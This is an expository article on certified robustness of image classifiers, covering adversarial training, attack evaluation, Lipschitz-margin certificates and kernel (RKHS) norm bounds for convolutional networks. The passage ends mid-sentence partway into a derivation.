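# Certified robustness and norm regularisation of deep networks: what kernel-based bounds add to adversarial training

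## What does an attack test show, and what does a certificate show?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that aims to prove that a model's prediction will stay the same when its input changes slightly. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that very small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make a deep network misclassify it, which is why such proofs are needed.

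Researchers have responded in two main ways. Some train the network on deliberately altered inputs and then attack it to measure how well it resists. Others limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, and use that limit to prove robustness. The limit may come from the network's individual layers or from a single norm that measures the size of the whole function. Kernel methods, an older family of techniques built on similarity functions, supply such norms.

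### The threat model and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ that an attacker adds to an input x so that the model errs on x + δ. The attacker may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation radius and ‖·‖ is a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit allows the attacker to change every pixel in an image by up to ε.

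On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Each photograph has 3,072 numbers, and if all of them change by 8/255, the total change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and radius. Most work also assumes a "white-box" attacker, defined in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), as one with full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters.

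Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and E for the average over the data. Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's problem, which is the inner maximum, and the training problem, which is the outer minimum. It perturbs each training input to raise the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed input.

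The inner maximum is hard to compute, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the radius and repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) )

where α is a step size and Π moves the point back into the allowed region if the step has left it. A single such step from the original input, as long as the whole radius, is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

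The loss PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and so guarantees nothing. Mądry and colleagues had reason to think the bound was close. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

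The standard measure of success is attack accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. It depends on the attacks as well as on the model. For example, Mądry and colleagues tested a single network on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% without perturbation, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

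### How defences fell to stronger attacks

For many other defences, the drop came later and was much larger. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient no longer pointed towards a harmful perturbation. Gradient-based attacks therefore failed even though such perturbations still existed.

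Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD itself. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make the attack stall, because the gradient rounds to zero when the network gives almost all probability to the correct class. Multiplying every score by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any prediction.

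AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

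Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models. Accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. In the worst cases, the result depended heavily on the attack's loss. For a CIFAR-10 defence with a published accuracy of 31.4%, the cross-entropy version of PGD left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the rescaling-proof version left 0.00%. A network from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is good evidence that adversarial training produces real resistance.

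AutoAttack has since become the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its designers offered it as a minimal test, and later cases bear out their caution. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network over noisy copies of an image. It scored 61.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. They then did the following, on 100 test images:

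- Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered the score to 54.0%.
- Building the perturbations on a copy of the model with a simpler averaging rule, then applying them to the original, lowered it to 32.6%.
- Averaging the gradient over the model's internal randomness lowered it to 27.5%.
- More steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

None of these techniques was new. The first version of the evaluation also had a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than allowed, so attack results need checking too. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used an attack designed for another defence to lower that defence's score from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%.

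### Proved, broken and unknown

The quantity everyone would like to know is true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. An attack test approaches it from above, since an attack may miss a perturbation that exists. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation within a stated radius alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate at the chosen radius. It approaches the true figure from below, since a proof method may fail on an input that is in fact robust. For the same model, test set, norm and radius,

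certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy.

Suppose a model faces 100 test images.

| Group of images | Number | Status at radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 10 | failed |
| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 28 | broken |
| Correct, no attack succeeds, no certificate | 21 | unknown |
| Correct, with a certificate | 41 | proved |

Attack accuracy is 62% (41 + 21) and certified accuracy is 41%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. If a stronger attack broke nine of the 21 unknown images and a sharper proof certified five of the others, the range would shrink to between 46% and 53%, with no change to the model.

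Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured attack accuracy, certified accuracy and true robust accuracy for one network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, at the large ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. PGD gave an attack accuracy of 60.8%, and an earlier certification method gave a certified accuracy of 37.5%. To find the true robust accuracy, Tjeng and colleagues wrote the network as a set of linear constraints and used a solver to determine exactly whether each test image could be misclassified within the radius. The problem stayed manageable because a yes-or-no variable was needed only for on-off units that they could not prove to be always on or always off within the radius. The true robust accuracy was 51.0%, so PGD had missed a harmful perturbation for about one image in ten, and the earlier method had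 missed a proof of robustness for more than one in eight.

Exact methods like these, called complete verification, do not scale to large networks. Li and colleagues explain that the problem is NP-complete, so the computation time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods prove weaker bounds, and when one of them fails to certify an input, either the input is not robust or the bound is too loose. The gap between the verified bound and the accuracy under attack can still be small for a network trained to be verifiable. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST model with a verified lower bound of 93.32% on robust accuracy and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96%.

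Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that a single counterexample inside the certified radius refutes a certificate. But one example can't refute a reported accuracy of 62% under attack, because that figure already allows for failures.

### The margin-over-Lipschitz certificate

One cheap way to obtain a certificate is to bound how fast the output can change. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so that

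|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a differentiable, single-output function on a convex domain equals the largest length of its gradient anywhere in that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

Take a classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose prediction is the sign of f(x). A perturbation δ moves the output by at most L‖δ‖. To flip the sign, it must move the output by at least |f(x)|. Any perturbation with L‖δ‖ < |f(x)| therefore leaves the prediction alone, which gives the certificate

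radius = |f(x)| / L.

The radius depends on the ratio of the output to L, so a large output alone does not guarantee a large radius. With f(x) = 0.6 and L = 2, the radius is 0.3. Multiplying f by ten raises the output to 6 and L to 20, which leaves the radius at 0.3.

With more classes, the relevant quantity is the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. (For two classes the margin is the label times f(x).) A perturbation can lower the correct score and raise a rival at the same time. The difference between two scores is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 in one place and −1 in another. That vector has length √2, so the difference can change up to √2 times as fast as the score vector itself. The certificate in the ℓ2 norm becomes

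radius = margin / (√2 · L),

a result of Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Once L is available, it costs one ordinary evaluation of the network. Two other families, randomised smoothing (a vote over noisy copies of the input) and interval methods (which carry ranges of values through the layers), reach certificates by other means.

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent, so a certificate alone does not measure a classifier's quality. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the Lipschitz constant L is the length of w, and the certified radius |f(x)| / L is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. No certificate could be sharper, but the radii are still tiny if the data lie close to the boundary.

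A network can also resist attack but be hard to certify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, one trained adversarially and the other trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Both had 95.9% accuracy under PGD attack. For the network trained on the provable bound, the solver reached a definite result for every image, in 3.5 seconds on average, and found that true accuracy under attack was 95.6%. For the adversarially trained network, it took 136 seconds per image, ran out of time on some, and could only place true accuracy under attack between 92.8% and 95.8%.

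A certified prediction can also be wrong, because a certificate only proves that the prediction is stable. If a model misclassifies an image with great confidence, applying the same formula to the predicted class proves that the error persists throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes such images by definition. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a certificate at every radius for every input, but its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

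### Where the constant comes from

Computing L exactly is infeasible for a deep network, but any proven upper bound still gives a valid certificate, because overestimating L only shrinks the radius. The simplest bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, since the constant of functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their individual constants. For a linear layer, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. This is the matrix's largest singular value, and it measures the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. The product of the spectral norms therefore bounds L for a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs.

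Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already computed such layer bounds and correctly concluded that a small bound rules out adversarial perturbations, but a large one does not show that any exist. The product of these bounds can be very pessimistic, since the perturbation that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), such bounds can also grow exponentially with depth, while the actual slope near a given input may be much smaller.

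Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated where the slack in the certified radius arises in a small network without regularisation. The product of the layer bounds was about 40 times the largest slope they could find anywhere. Replacing that global slope with the largest one found near each input increased the radius by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times the resulting radius. The factor of 40 may be an overestimate, since a search for steep slopes can miss the steepest. Even so, most of the slack came from multiplying the layer bounds together, and little came from using one constant for the whole input space. A bound that treats the network as a single function could therefore be tighter.

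## How does a kernel-space norm limit what a perturbation can do?

Kernel methods give each function a single norm, which bounds how far the output can move between any two inputs. The strength of the guarantee from a small norm depends on how the kernel measures distance.

### Kernels, feature maps and the norm

A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity between two inputs that equals an inner product:

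k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩.

The feature map Φ turns each input into a vector in a Hilbert space, which may have infinitely many dimensions but has lengths and angles that behave as in ordinary geometry. A symmetric function k is a kernel exactly when the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, for any inputs xᵢ and weights cᵢ. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), have a short formula even though Φ has infinitely many coordinates.

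A kernel method predicts with a function f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, which is linear in the features Φ(x) but can be strongly curved in x. For example, the kernel (xx′)² on the real line has the feature map Φ(x) = x², so every such f is a parabola. The functions of this form make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) H. The RKHS norm ‖f‖_H is the length of the shortest w that produces f. If the kernel is the inner product x·x′, then Φ(x) = x and the norm of f(x) = w·x is the length of w, which is also the Lipschitz constant of f.

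The word "reproducing" refers to an identity in the standard definitions, which Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out. The function k(·, x) can itself serve as the feature vector of x, and its inner product with f reproduces the value f(x). It follows that a weighted sum of kernels, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), has the norm

‖f‖²_H = Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i and j.

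For a function in this form, computing the norm takes only kernel evaluations.

### From the norm to a certificate

The difference between two outputs is also an inner product:

f(x) − f(x′) = ⟨f, Φ(x) − Φ(x′)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

The first factor depends only on the trained function and the second only on the kernel and the two inputs. Expanding the square gives the feature distance without reference to Φ:

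‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

Fiedler describes this inequality as folklore and reads it as a Lipschitz statement: ‖f‖_H is a Lipschitz constant of f when the kernel measures the distance between inputs. An attacker's budget, however, limits ‖x − x′‖, the distance in the input space. To connect the two, the feature map must be non-expansive, meaning that it never increases a distance:

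‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂.

The two inequalities together give |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖_H ‖x − x′‖₂. For a two-class problem, no perturbation shorter than

radius = |f(x)| / ‖f‖_H

can change the sign of f. With several classes, each score is a function in H and so is the difference between two scores. The certified radius is then the smallest value, over the rival classes j, of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖f_y − f_j‖_H, where y is the predicted class.

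Not every kernel has a non-expansive feature map. With the kernel (xx′)², for example, the function f(x) = x² has norm 1, but its slope 2x grows without limit, so the norm alone cannot certify a fixed robustness radius.

When Φ is non-expansive, ‖f‖_H is a valid Lipschitz constant for f in the input space. The exact Lipschitz constant L is the smallest valid one, so L ≤ ‖f‖_H, and the radius |f(x)| / ‖f‖_H is at most |f(x)| / L. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same inequality as a lower bound on ‖f‖_H and builds training penalties from that bound.

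The norm is still useful because, for a sum of kernels, it can be computed in a finite number of steps, while finding L requires finding the steepest slope over the whole input space. The norm also bounds the effect of other changes to an input, such as shifting the whole picture, if the resulting feature distance is bounded.

### Two points on a line

A small example shows where these bounds are loose. It has two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = +1 with label +1, and uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The kernel's feature map is non-expansive because it sends two points at distance d to features whose squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−d²/2), which is at most d².

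Among all functions in H that equal −1 and +1 at the two points, choose the one with the smallest norm. Any part of f orthogonal to Φ(−1) and Φ(+1) would add to the norm without changing either value, so the best function combines only the two kernels. By symmetry it is

f(x) = a [ k(x, 1) − k(x, −1) ].

The condition f(1) = 1 gives a = 1/(1 − e⁻²) ≈ 1.157. The norm formula gives ‖f‖²_H = 2a²(1 − e⁻²) = 2a ≈ 2.313, so ‖f‖_H ≈ 1.52. The slopes of the two terms both peak at x = 0, where they sum to L = 2a·e^(−1/2) ≈ 1.40.

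At x = 1 the output is 1, and the function changes sign at x = 0, so the true distance to the decision boundary is 1. The available certificates fall short of it by different amounts:

| Bound used at x = 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Output divided by the RKHS norm | 0.66 |
| RKHS norm with the exact kernel distance | 0.70 |
| Output divided by the exact Lipschitz constant | 0.71 |
| RKHS norm with the angle between feature vectors | 0.75 |
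| True distance to the boundary | 1.00 |

The second row skips the non-expansive step. Its radius is the solution r of 2 − 2exp(−r²/2) = (1/1.52)², which uses the true feature distance instead of its upper bound. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality for the pair −1 and +1, since f points along Φ(1) − Φ(−1). The looseness for this pair comes from the feature map, which places two inputs at distance 2 only 1.32 apart in feature space.

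The Lipschitz certificate instead falls short because a single constant has to allow for the steepest slope along the whole path. The slope is steepest at the boundary, where it is 1.40, but is only 0.31 at x = 1.

The fourth row exceeds the Lipschitz radius, even though the simple norm formula never can. It uses the known value f(x) = m as well as the norm. When k(x, x) = 1 everywhere, all feature vectors have length 1. Split f into a part of length m along Φ(x) and an orthogonal part of length √(‖f‖²_H − m²). In the worst case, the orthogonal part pulls the output down as strongly as the angle between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) allows. The output stays positive as long as k(x, x′) is positive and

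k(x, x′)² > 1 − m²/‖f‖²_H.

In the example, this holds up to a distance of 0.75. An extreme case is f(x) = k(x, 0), a single Gaussian bump that never changes sign. At its peak, the angle condition certifies every distance, while the exact Lipschitz constant certifies only 1.65 and the norm formula 1.

The certified radius also depends on the kernel's width. Because k(x, x) = 1, the output can never exceed the norm, so the simple formula never certifies a radius greater than 1. With the two points at −s and +s, the certified radius is 0.242 at s = 0.25, where the true radius is 0.25, but only 0.71 at s = 3, where the true radius is 3. A Gaussian kernel three times as wide would raise the certified radius at s = 3 to 1.97.

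### Smooth and rough kernels

The exponential kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖), also called the Laplace kernel, looks similar to the Gaussian but has a sharp point at x = x′. Its squared feature distance is

2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − x′‖) ≤ 2γ‖x − x′‖,

and for small changes the two sides are almost equal. The feature distance therefore grows like the square root of the input distance. A change of 0.0001 with γ = 1 gives a feature distance of about 0.014, or 141 times the change itself. Putting this into the norm inequality gives

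radius = (1/2γ) · ( |f(x)| / ‖f‖_H )².

Halving the ratio of output to norm now divides the radius by four.

With γ = 1, the two training points, −1 and +1, have similarity e⁻², as they did with the Gaussian kernel, so the minimum-norm function has the same coefficients and the same norm, 1.52. But the certified radius at x = 1 drops from 0.66 to 0.22, or to 0.24 with the exact kernel distance. The function itself is slightly less steep than the Gaussian one, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.31, and the boundary is still at distance 1. The certified radius is smaller because the same RKHS also contains much steeper functions with that norm.

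Fiedler proves the general version. If the kernel is Lipschitz in each argument with constant L_k, then functions in its RKHS satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ √(2L_k) · ‖f‖_H · √‖x − x′‖.

A Lipschitz kernel guarantees only square-root continuity for the functions in its space. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) places the exponential and Gaussian kernels in one family, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖^p) with 0 < p ≤ 2. In this family, feature distance grows like the input distance to the power p/2, so only the Gaussian kernel (p = 2) gives a certified radius proportional to the function's output divided by its norm.

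Rough kernels matter here because they describe some neural networks. When a network is very wide, its weights barely move during training, and it behaves like a kernel method whose kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, studied this kernel for two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that its feature map is not Lipschitz, and that its RKHS contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. What remains is a bound of the square-root kind:

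‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ √( min(‖x‖, ‖x′‖) · ‖x − x′‖ ) + 2‖x − x′‖.

The roughness comes from training the first layer. The gradient with respect to those weights contains the derivative of each ReLU, which jumps between 0 and 1 when the ReLU's input crosses zero. If only the last layer is trained, the limiting kernel has a non-expansive feature map. But the full NTK approximates a wider range of functions well, so there is a trade-off between smoothness and approximation. Bietti and Mairal also note that networks of finite width lie outside the NTK's RKHS, and suggest that this mismatch may contribute to adversarial instability.

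Adding layers does not remove the roughness. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) shows that, on the unit sphere, the RKHS of the NTK for a fully connected ReLU network of any depth contains the same functions as the RKHS of the Laplace kernel.

### A convolutional network as one function

A linear relation between norm and radius for deep networks requires a deep kernel with a non-expansive feature map. Bietti and Mairal (2019) built one in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, modelled on a convolutional network. This is the usual architecture for images, and it applies the same small filters at every position. They treat an image as a map that assigns a vector to each location, at first the three colour values. Each layer performs three operations.

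1. **Patch extraction.** At every location, the layer collects the vectors from a small surrounding region into one longer vector, the patch. A scaling factor compensates for the overlap between patches, so the total length of the signal stays the same.
2. **Kernel mapping.** The layer replaces each patch z by its feature vector φ(z) in the RKHS of a kernel on patches. An ordinary network would apply its learned filters and activation function here. The kernel mapping involves no learned weights.
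3. **Pooling.** The layer averages the feature vectors of neighbouring locations with Gaussian weights. The output is again a map from locations to vectors, and the next layer starts from it.

The patch kernel has the form

K(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ κ(u), with u = ⟨z, z′⟩ / (‖z‖ ‖z′‖),

where u is the cosine of the angle between the patches and κ is a power series with non-negative coefficients. Bietti and Mairal require κ(1) = 1 and κ′(1) = 1. One choice is κ(u) = e^(u−1), which is the Gaussian kernel for patches of length 1. Another is κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), the inverse polynomial kernel.

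These two conditions make the mapping non-expansive. Because the coefficients are non-negative, the slope of κ between −1 and 1 never exceeds its value at 1, which is 1. Going down from κ(1) = 1, the curve therefore stays on or above the line κ = u, so K(z, z′) ≥ ⟨z, z′⟩. Then

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2K(z, z′) ≤ ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2⟨z, z′⟩ = ‖z − z′‖².

Patch extraction preserves distances and averaging cannot increase them, so the whole feature map Φ is non-expansive in the ℓ2 norm, regardless of the number of layers. The Lipschitz constant of 1 is the best possible, since some pairs of signals remain almost as far apart under Φ.

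This guarantee depends on a kernel that practitioners might not choose. If κ′(1) is larger than 1, each layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to √κ′(1), and these factors multiply across layers. Bietti and Mairal report that these sharper kernels usually classify better, and they used κ′(1) = 1/0.65² ≈ 2.37 in their experiments. Two such layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to 2.37, which would divide every certified radius by the same factor.

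### Which networks belong to the space

The final kernel is the inner product of two images' last-layer representations, and its RKHS contains every function that is linear in that representation. Convolutional networks enter through their activation functions. Let σ be an activation with the power series σ(u) = Σ aⱼuʲ, let bⱼ be the coefficients of κ, and define

C²(t) = Σ (aⱼ² / bⱼ) tʲ.

If C²(‖g‖²) is finite, the patch RKHS contains the unit

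z ↦ ‖z‖ σ( ⟨g, z⟩ / ‖z‖ ),

and the squared norm of this unit is at most C²(‖g‖²). A filter in the next layer is a weighted combination of such units at different positions, so the argument repeats layer by layer until it covers the whole network.

The ReLU does not satisfy this condition because it has a kink at zero, whereas a convergent power series is smooth. Bietti and Mairal show that a smoothed ReLU satisfies it for useful kernels, including the inverse polynomial kernel. Their kernel space therefore contains networks with the same architecture and weights as a ReLU network, but with smoothed activations.

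The smoothed units also divide by the length of the patch before applying σ and multiply by it afterwards. These two operations cancel for an exact ReLU but not for a smoothed one. The length is measured in the kernel representation, so putting a smooth activation into an ordinary network does not by itself produce a member of the space.

For certification, this means that the radius |f(x)| / ‖f‖_H holds for the smoothed network f. A deployed ReLU network g is a different function and does not inherit the certificate. It would do so with a correction if someone proved that f and g differ by at most η throughout the neighbourhood. In that case the prediction of g would keep the sign of f(x) within

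radius = ( |f(x)| − η ) / ‖f‖_H.

Bietti and colleagues use one symbol for both the smoothed network and the real one, and acknowledge that the two may make different predictions. They hope that methods derived from the smoothed network will also regularise the real one. That hope is a reasonable basis for a training method, which experiments can test, but not for proving anything about an individual prediction.

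### An upper bound from the layers

Even for the smoothed network, nobody can evaluate the norm directly, because the deep kernel is intractable at realistic sizes. A certificate needs an upper bound on it. Bietti and Mairal derive one from the weights:

‖f‖²_H ≤ ‖w‖² · C²( ‖Wₙ‖² · C²( ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² · … C²( ‖W₂‖² · C²( ‖W₁‖²_F ) ) … ) ).

Here w holds the weights of the final linear layer and Wₖ the filters of layer k. From the second layer on, ‖Wₖ‖ combines the spectral norms of the filter matrices at each position in the patch. The first layer uses the Frobenius norm instead (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Read from the inside out, the formula bounds the units of the first layer, passes that bound through the second layer's weights and activation, and continues to the output.

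The previous section raised the possibility that a bound on the whole function would avoid the slack from multiplying layers. The RKHS norm itself might do so, but this upper bound goes back to the layers. If the activation is the identity and the kernel is linear, C²(t) = t and the bound becomes

‖f‖_H ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖Wₙ‖ ⋯ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖_F.

For a plain network without convolutions, this is the familiar product of spectral norms with a larger first factor.

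With a curved activation, the bound on ‖f‖_H depends sharply on whether the layer norms exceed 1. For example, when κ(u) = e^(u−1) also serves as the activation, C²(t) = e^(t−1). If every layer norm and ‖w‖ are at most 1, the bound is also at most 1. If three layers each have a squared norm of 2 and ‖w‖ = 1, the nested values of C² are about 2.7, then 84, then 9 × 10⁷². The bound is then about 3 × 10³⁶, although the product of the layer norms is only 2.8. Bietti and Mairal stress that the true RKHS norm may be far below its bound, but a certificate must rely on a proven bound.

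An exact ReLU network has no finite norm in this space. For such networks, Bietti and Mairal instead use the product of the layers' spectral norms, which was already available without a kernel.

One kind of model avoids both difficulties. A convolutional kernel network keeps the kernel mapping but projects each feature vector onto the span of a finite set of reference patches z₁, …, z_p. The projection has explicit coordinates,

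ψ(z) = K_ZZ^(−1/2) · ( K(z₁, z), …, K(z_p, z) ),

where K_ZZ is the matrix of similarities between the reference patches. A projection cannot increase distances, so the full map remains non-expansive if the patch kernels are. The prediction is linear in the last layer's coordinates, f(x) = ⟨w, ψₙ(x)⟩, where ψₙ(x) is the output of the whole stack. The length of w then bounds the function's rate of change, and |f(x)| / ‖w‖ is a certificate for the model that actually runs. The projection discards some information about the image, and a certificate of this kind can still be small if w is long.

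### Shifts and warps

An ℓ2 ball poorly describes many changes that preserve a picture's content. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour image, with values between 0 and 1, is black on the left half and white on the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right changes only one column, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of √96 ≈ 9.8, while a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ radius has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74. A ball large enough to include the shift would also include many pictures with different content.

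Bietti and Mairal therefore bound the effect of a deformation directly. A displacement field τ assigns to each location u a movement τ(u), and the deformed image x_τ has the value x(u − τ(u)) at u. Their theorem states that

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ( C₁ (1 + n) ‖∇τ‖∞ + (C₂ / σₙ) ‖τ‖∞ ) ‖x‖.

The terms have the following meanings:

- ‖τ‖∞ is the largest distance that any part of the image moves.
- ‖∇τ‖∞ is the largest rate at which the movement changes from place to place, so it measures local stretching, squeezing and rotation. It is zero for a pure shift, and the theorem requires it to be at most 1/2.
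- n is the number of layers.
- σₙ is the width of the last pooling step, measured in the original image.
- C₁ depends on the pooling filter and on the size of the patches relative to the pooling width of the layer below. C₂ depends only on the filter and the number of spatial dimensions.
- ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector.

The proof bounds how much the result changes when the deformation is applied after an operation instead of before it. Kernel mapping acts on each location separately, so the order makes no difference. Patch extraction and pooling also give the same result in either order under a pure shift, but under a warp the two results differ by at most C₁‖∇τ‖∞. Each of the n layers contributes one such difference and the final pooling contributes another, which gives the factor 1 + n. The second term comes from moving an image that has already been blurred at width σₙ.

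For a two-dimensional image and Gaussian pooling, C₂ is about 5.0. If the last pooling width is 10 pixels, a one-pixel shift moves the representation of any image x by at most half of ‖x‖. The representations of an image and its shifted copy can never be more than 2‖x‖ apart, so the bound on shifts is informative only when the pooling width exceeds about 2.5 times the shift.

The factor 1 + n weakens the stability guarantee as layers are added, but deeper networks can use smaller patches. In two dimensions, C₁ grows roughly with the cube of the relative patch size, while the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the final pooling width. Bietti and Mairal conclude that many layers with small patches, such as 3 by 3 pixels, give the better guarantee. The theorem assumes an initial blur, which limits how fine the detail in the image can be, and ignores effects at the image's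 border.

The prediction changes by at most the bound times ‖f‖_H. If this product is smaller than |f(x)|, no deformation of that size changes the prediction's sign. The same norm thus limits the effect of both ℓ2 perturbations and deformations. For an ordinary ReLU network, the deformation bound still holds with the product of the layers' spectral norms and the length of the final weights in place of ‖f‖_H.

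Bietti and Mairal tested the feature map on handwritten digits, using two layers so that they could compute the full kernel. They compared a picture of a 5 with deformed copies of itself and with other digits. On average, the deformed copies were closest in feature distance, other 5s came next, and different digits were furthest. The distance grew almost linearly with the size of the deformation, as the theorem predicts. Stronger pooling in the last layer reduced the distance that shifts added, and larger patches made the representation less stable.

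## How can training control a norm that cannot be computed?

Kernel methods normally limit the RKHS norm by adding it to the training objective. For a deep network f with weights θ and n training examples, this would mean solving

min over θ of (1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²_H,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The deep kernel is too expensive to evaluate, so nobody can compute the second term. Bietti and colleagues instead train with quantities that lie on either side of the norm:

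lower bound ≤ ‖f‖_H ≤ upper bound.

The lower bounds on the norm come from changing inputs and measuring how far the output moves, while the upper bounds are computed from the weights. Both hold for the smoothed network that belongs to the RKHS, but the training methods apply the same formulas to the ordinary ReLU network.

A network with two inputs is small enough to compare the bounds by hand. Its first layer is W₁ = diag(3, 1), its second layer is W₂ = (1, 3), and a ReLU sits between them:

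f(x) = ReLU(3x₁) + 3 · ReLU(x₂).

The gradient is (3, 3) where both inputs are positive, has length 3 where only one is positive, and is zero where both are negative. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length, √18 ≈ 4.24. An exact ReLU network has no finite RKHS norm, so in this example the bounds lie on either side of the Lipschitz constant rather than the RKHS norm.

### Lower bounds from changed inputs

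The length of a vector in a Hilbert space equals its largest inner product with any vector of length at most 1:

‖f‖_H = sup ⟨f, u⟩ over all u in H with ‖u‖_H ≤ 1.

The maximum occurs when u points along f. We cannot search every u, because H may have infinitely many dimensions. But the maximum over any subset of these vectors is a lower bound on the norm, because it cannot exceed the maximum over all of them.

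Differences between feature vectors make a convenient subset, because their inner product with f is a difference between two outputs. The feature map is non-expansive, so Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) has length at most 1 whenever ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1. This gives the adversarial perturbation penalty:

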